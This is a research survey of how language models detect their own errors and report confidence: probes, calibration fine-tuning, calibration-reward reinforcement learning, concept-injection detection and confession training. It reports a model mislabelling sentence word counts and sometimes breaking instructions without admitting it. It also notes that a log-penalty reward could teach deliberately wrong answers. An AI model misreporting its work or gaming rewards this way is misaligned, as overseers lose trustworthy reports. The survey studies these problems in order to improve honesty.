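If correctness probes mostly detect a model's own judgement, changing what they detect may change the model's confidence without improving its answers. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) found this in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Steering LLaDA along a correctness direction slightly changed the probability it assigned to its own answer, but didn't change its accuracy or the probability it assigned to the right answer.

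*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for written reasoning. Activations predicted errors early, even when the text showed no sign of an error, but four kinds of intervention using this signal failed to improve the answers. The paper describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal. An intervention could also fail because the model has no better answer available, so these results don't rule out using such signals to warn of errors.

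### Errors that look like knowledge

Some wrong answers are hard for a model to tell from right ones because it produces both in the same way. A model trained on many texts about Barack Obama and Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but he does have a link to Chicago. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may complete the same sentence about her with "Portland", which is just a guess.

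In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They stopped each model from using the name in the question and measured how much its predictions changed. They classified an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

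They then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe worked well on guesses but much less well on associated errors. The answer's probability did not help with these errors, because the model produced them with about as much certainty as right answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

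Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, is a property of the question, and it predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did. Someone who knew only how famous each person was could have predicted most of these errors, so even a good score on them is weak evidence of privileged access.

Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name at least as much as the average right answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements they used to sort the errors. But associated errors also resembled right answers in measurements the researchers did not use for sorting, such as the strength of the name's representation in the early layers.

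### Which errors each mechanism can catch

Each mechanism depends on a particular sign of trouble, so it fails when an error doesn't produce that sign.

| Mechanism | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Words that clash with the text before them | Plausible falsehoods |
| First-order confidence | Answers that barely beat an alternative | Wrong answers with a large lead |
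| Digit matching | Two figures that should agree but don't | The same wrong figure in both places |
| Name familiarity | Invented facts about obscure people | Wrong facts about famous people |
| Evaluation after the answer | Answers that fit the question poorly once complete | Wrong answers that seem to fit as well as the right one |

A confident misreading of the sales table could escape all five signals. If the model reads 340 as 240 and writes a total of 575, that answer may still have a high probability and a large lead over the alternatives. The digits will match if the model repeats 575 in its summary, and there is no unfamiliar name to lower its confidence. Checking the answer afterward would help only if the model read the 340 correctly this time, or if a rough estimate showed that 575 was too low.

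Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for associated and unassociated errors, because the two come from different internal processes and need different detection strategies. Separate results are also useful because the mix of errors varies with how well known the subject is. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular names and 29% on the most popular. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of unassociated errors and 30% of associated ones would catch about 89% of all errors in the first group and 73% in the second. A tester who used only obscure names would overestimate how well the detector works on the people and places that users are more likely to ask about.

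## What models learn when trained to report confidence

Gemma's activations contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect, which is a reason to train models to report confidence better. Such training usually works, at least on questions like those in the training data. The model may have learned to report a signal it already had, or it may have learned something new, such as how often it gets a certain kind of table wrong. These two possibilities lead to different results on unfamiliar questions, so the most informative experiments test a trained model on material far from its training data.

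### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

The most direct method is to work out what a model's confidence should have been and fine-tune it to state that figure. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B:

1. They sampled several answers to each training question and noted the most common answer and the share of samples that agreed with it.
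2. They calculated how often the common answer was right at each level of agreement. If answers with 90% agreement were right 70% of the time, the target confidence for those answers was 70%.
3. They added a little noise to the targets, so that the model wouldn't settle on a few round numbers.
4. They fine-tuned the model to write the common answer with its target confidence.

After training, the model needs only one sample per question. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's results after training on the first three sets of questions.

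| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School word problems | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The gains were much smaller in new subjects, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

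Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version without the second step, using raw agreement between samples as the target. It separated right from wrong answers just as well, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on the three familiar datasets was between 0.25 and 0.40. The correctness data therefore only rescaled the confidence scores. The model could separate right from wrong answers because it had learned to estimate agreement between samples without generating them.

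In a second task, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task didn't reliably improve performance on the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines instead of one way of reading out its uncertainty. Both tasks might instead use the same signal, which the model has to learn to express separately in each format. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1 mini on both, but left Llama worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone did.

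### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many answers, and training makes the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Reasoning models usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from that reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence.

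| | States 90% | States 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 for stating 30% confidence and −0.27 for stating 90%. If the chance is 90%, the average reward is 0.81 for stating 90% confidence and 0.45 for stating 30%.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, the average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so a model trained this way could learn to give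 wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets.

| Method | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
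|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on the trained task by less than one percentage point. The models wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence, but the reward affected calibration more than the analysis did. A model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when the prompt asked it for the same analysis.

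The separate classifier was a second copy of the base model, trained to judge the reasoning and answers of the model trained only for correctness. It did almost as well as RLCR on the trained task. After training on mathematics, it did better (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), although RLCR caught up when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of uncertainty analysis. A separate model that reads the reasoning can therefore learn to give confidence estimates of similar quality on familiar tasks. RLCR's lead on other tasks is more interesting, but it isn't a clean test of privileged access because the two methods rated different models' answers.

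#### Lower figures or better judgement

Later work suggests that RLCR's gains on unfamiliar tasks come mostly from lower confidence. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and tested them on general reasoning and factual questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
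| Qwen3 8B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved greatly, but the models were hardly better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also reports confidence in its reasoning and is penalised for high values when the answer is wrong. This reduced ECE to between 0.16 and 0.19, but AUROC was higher than with RLCR only for Qwen3. The method also recovered some lost accuracy. On mathematics, the Llama model scored 59.5% after training for correctness alone, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with the new method.

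*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that AUROC can fall during this kind of training even as ECE and the Brier score improve. One cause appears to be the narrow range of confidence values that models try. If every attempt at a question states 90% or 95% confidence, training has few alternatives to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use more of the scale doubled the number of different values it tried and improved all three scores. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3 14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 training steps under a similar reward, although the researchers had tuned the set-up only lightly. In *CALIBER*, confidence stated before the answer also collapsed to a handful of values unless the researchers trained it before adding the other rewards.

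The two parts of the reward can also conflict. Confident answers tend to be right more often, so training for accuracy makes them more common, but an overconfident model needs to become less confident to be calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that this conflict occurs, assuming that confident answers are right more often. Damani and colleagues' proof still holds because it describes the best possible outcome, not how training gets there.

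### Accuracy on familiar topics, consistency elsewhere

These studies measure how much confidence improves. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) examines what the improved confidence tracks. The researchers trained ten small open models on five sets of multiple-choice questions: two on academic subjects and two on arithmetic, with four or ten options, and one on medicine, with four. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers used the probability a model gave the right option as its accuracy on that question.

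The researchers then added a linear output to the end of each model and trained it, along with a small set of extra weights throughout the model, to predict that accuracy before the model answered. They reserved whole topics for testing. For example, the medical training questions excluded ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. They chose the topics so that each model's accuracy was similar in training and testing.

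Before training, the percentages the models wrote had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the confidence given by an added linear output had a correlation of 0.73. Because the two figures come from different kinds of output, the difference doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers used written percentages as the baseline because an untrained linear output would give arbitrary numbers. They could also have trained the linear output alone, with the rest of the model frozen. A result near 0.73 would have meant that the information was already in the model before training.

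#### Measuring output consistency

Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which they define as

output consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, −Σ p ln p. The result is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives one option a probability of 1.

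Suppose a model picks the same option 95% of the time and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three. Its entropy is 0.25, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or 1.39, so its output consistency is 1 − 0.25/1.39 = 0.82. Its accuracy is 0.95 if the option it usually picks is right, and below 0.02 if that option is wrong. Output consistency is the same in both cases, so a confidence figure that follows it will be just as high when the model is usually wrong.

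After Qwen3.5 9B was trained to report confidence, its predicted accuracy on held-out medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

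In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic was multiplication by a single digit, which closely resembles the eight kinds of sum in the training data. When the researchers tested the arithmetic models on academic or medical questions, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the trained confidence resembled consistency.

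On academic and medical questions, confidence first tracked consistency. With further training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

The last layers of a model lead directly to its answer probabilities, so a confidence output placed there might just copy them. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the study with the output halfway through the model. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match between the two in arithmetic mostly disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency on unfamiliar topics.

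Kale found less general transfer. Confidence signals in the activations carried over between similar datasets but did not consistently help across factual recall, logic and mathematics. However, Kale measured calibration, which can fail in a new subject even when the ranking of answers carries over.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

In Yax and colleagues' terms, consistency is first-person self-knowledge, and accuracy on familiar topics is third-person knowledge. Consistency is available as a signal for any question, including those on new topics. Knowledge of accuracy has to come from past results, and a model can learn that it is poor at long multiplication without learning anything about its knowledge of history.

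A model can't use introspection to detect an error it makes consistently, such as misreading a sales table the same way every time. Only past results could lower its confidence, for example if it had often misread tables with the same layout during training.

The preference for consistency comes from a lack of other signals, not from a failure of the training method. Suppose a model gives 95% of its probability to one option on each of 100 questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. If nothing in its activations distinguishes the other 20, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the same for all 100 questions: the average accuracy of its sampled answers, about 76% (0.95 × 0.80). Better training can't remove the errors from this high-confidence group unless it finds another signal.

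Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may not be able to detect such errors itself. Their experiment supports this only for predictions made before the answer and without reasoning. Gemma identified some of its wrong trivia answers after giving them, regardless of their log-probability, so some consistent errors may be detectable once the model has a complete answer to evaluate. Yax and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and small models, and they didn't train a different model to predict the same results. Xiao and colleagues found that another model could make such predictions about as well, as one would expect if they relied on third-person knowledge.

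### Training a model to detect injected concepts

Models not trained for the task detect injected concepts only some of the time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect them, using 500 concepts. Half of the detection examples contained an injection that the model had to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either random noise or no injection, and in both cases the correct answer was that no concept had been injected.

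On 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Results varied widely among the seven models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections. None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test's 125 runs without an injection. In a separate test that varied where the injection took place, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of the runs without one.

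The trained ability was narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested the model on activation patterns for concepts that were calculated in other ways and adjusted to the same size. The model detected 64% to 96% of patterns that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training patterns, but at most 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. The researchers conclude that it had learned to detect particular directions, not anomalies in general. However, the training had taught the models to ignore random noise, which discouraged them from learning to detect anomalies more generally.

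They also argue that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation. In the trained Gemma, different injected patterns gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the later layers, which led to a report. The untrained model transformed the patterns in a similarly regular way, but the result didn't trigger a report. This is weak evidence of an existing ability to detect injections, because a change in one layer always affects later layers, whether or not the model uses that change. The success of Macar and colleagues' learned bias vector is better evidence, because a single fixed vector is much less able to create a new mechanism than new weights throughout the model.

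Detection didn't help the models resist an injection. When the researchers injected patterns that favoured a wrong answer, the five models they tested gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often after training than before, partly because the untrained models often became incoherent instead. The training also damaged other skills. For example, Gemma's score on school word problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The detection signal seems to have affected little beyond the report, which falls short of Singh and colleagues' standard for a second-order process.

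A transfer test could show whether the training had brought out a general ability. Researchers would train a model only on injected concepts and untouched runs, without teaching it to ignore noise. They would then test it on zeroed, rescaled or swapped activations, and on prompts that push a concept without any injection. A model with a general monitor should report the altered activations but not the prompts. Ferrara's copy of Qwen, fine-tuned on alterations that carry no concept, would allow the same test in reverse.

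Researchers can also train only the behaviour and then ask the model to report on it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. A 32-billion-parameter model could then describe those preferences fairly accurately without being trained to do so. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense and must have drawn on what it had learned. This is stronger evidence of an existing ability to introspect than accurate reports from a model trained to give them, though the model may have worked out the preferences by simulating its own choices.

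### Training a model to admit failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report failures that they might otherwise leave out of their answers. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking received a further message requesting a "confession". The model had to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only the honesty of this report, and the score didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model didn't lose reward by admitting a failure.

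In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with those word counts even though their lengths didn't match, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions. It would have hidden or missed about 9% of its failures if it broke them in half of the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

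Almost all the missed failures came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. This suggests that the training mainly made the model more willing to report what it had already detected. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) also supports this interpretation. GPT-4.1 became much more likely to disclose hidden instructions after it was trained only to admit factual errors, and it needed no new ability to do so because it could already read those instructions in its prompt.

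To find out whether confession training also improves detection, a tester could compare failures that leave a trace in the transcript, such as an error when an agent tries to open a sales file, with failures that don't, such as misreading 340 as 240. The tester would train the model on the first kind and test it on the second, with correct totals mixed in to measure false alarms, and would give the same transcripts to a second model for comparison. If confessions improved only for failures with a trace, the training would have made the model more likely to report failures without improving detection. If the trained model also became better than the second model at recognising its own misreadings, the training would have brought out or created access to information that isn't in the transcript.
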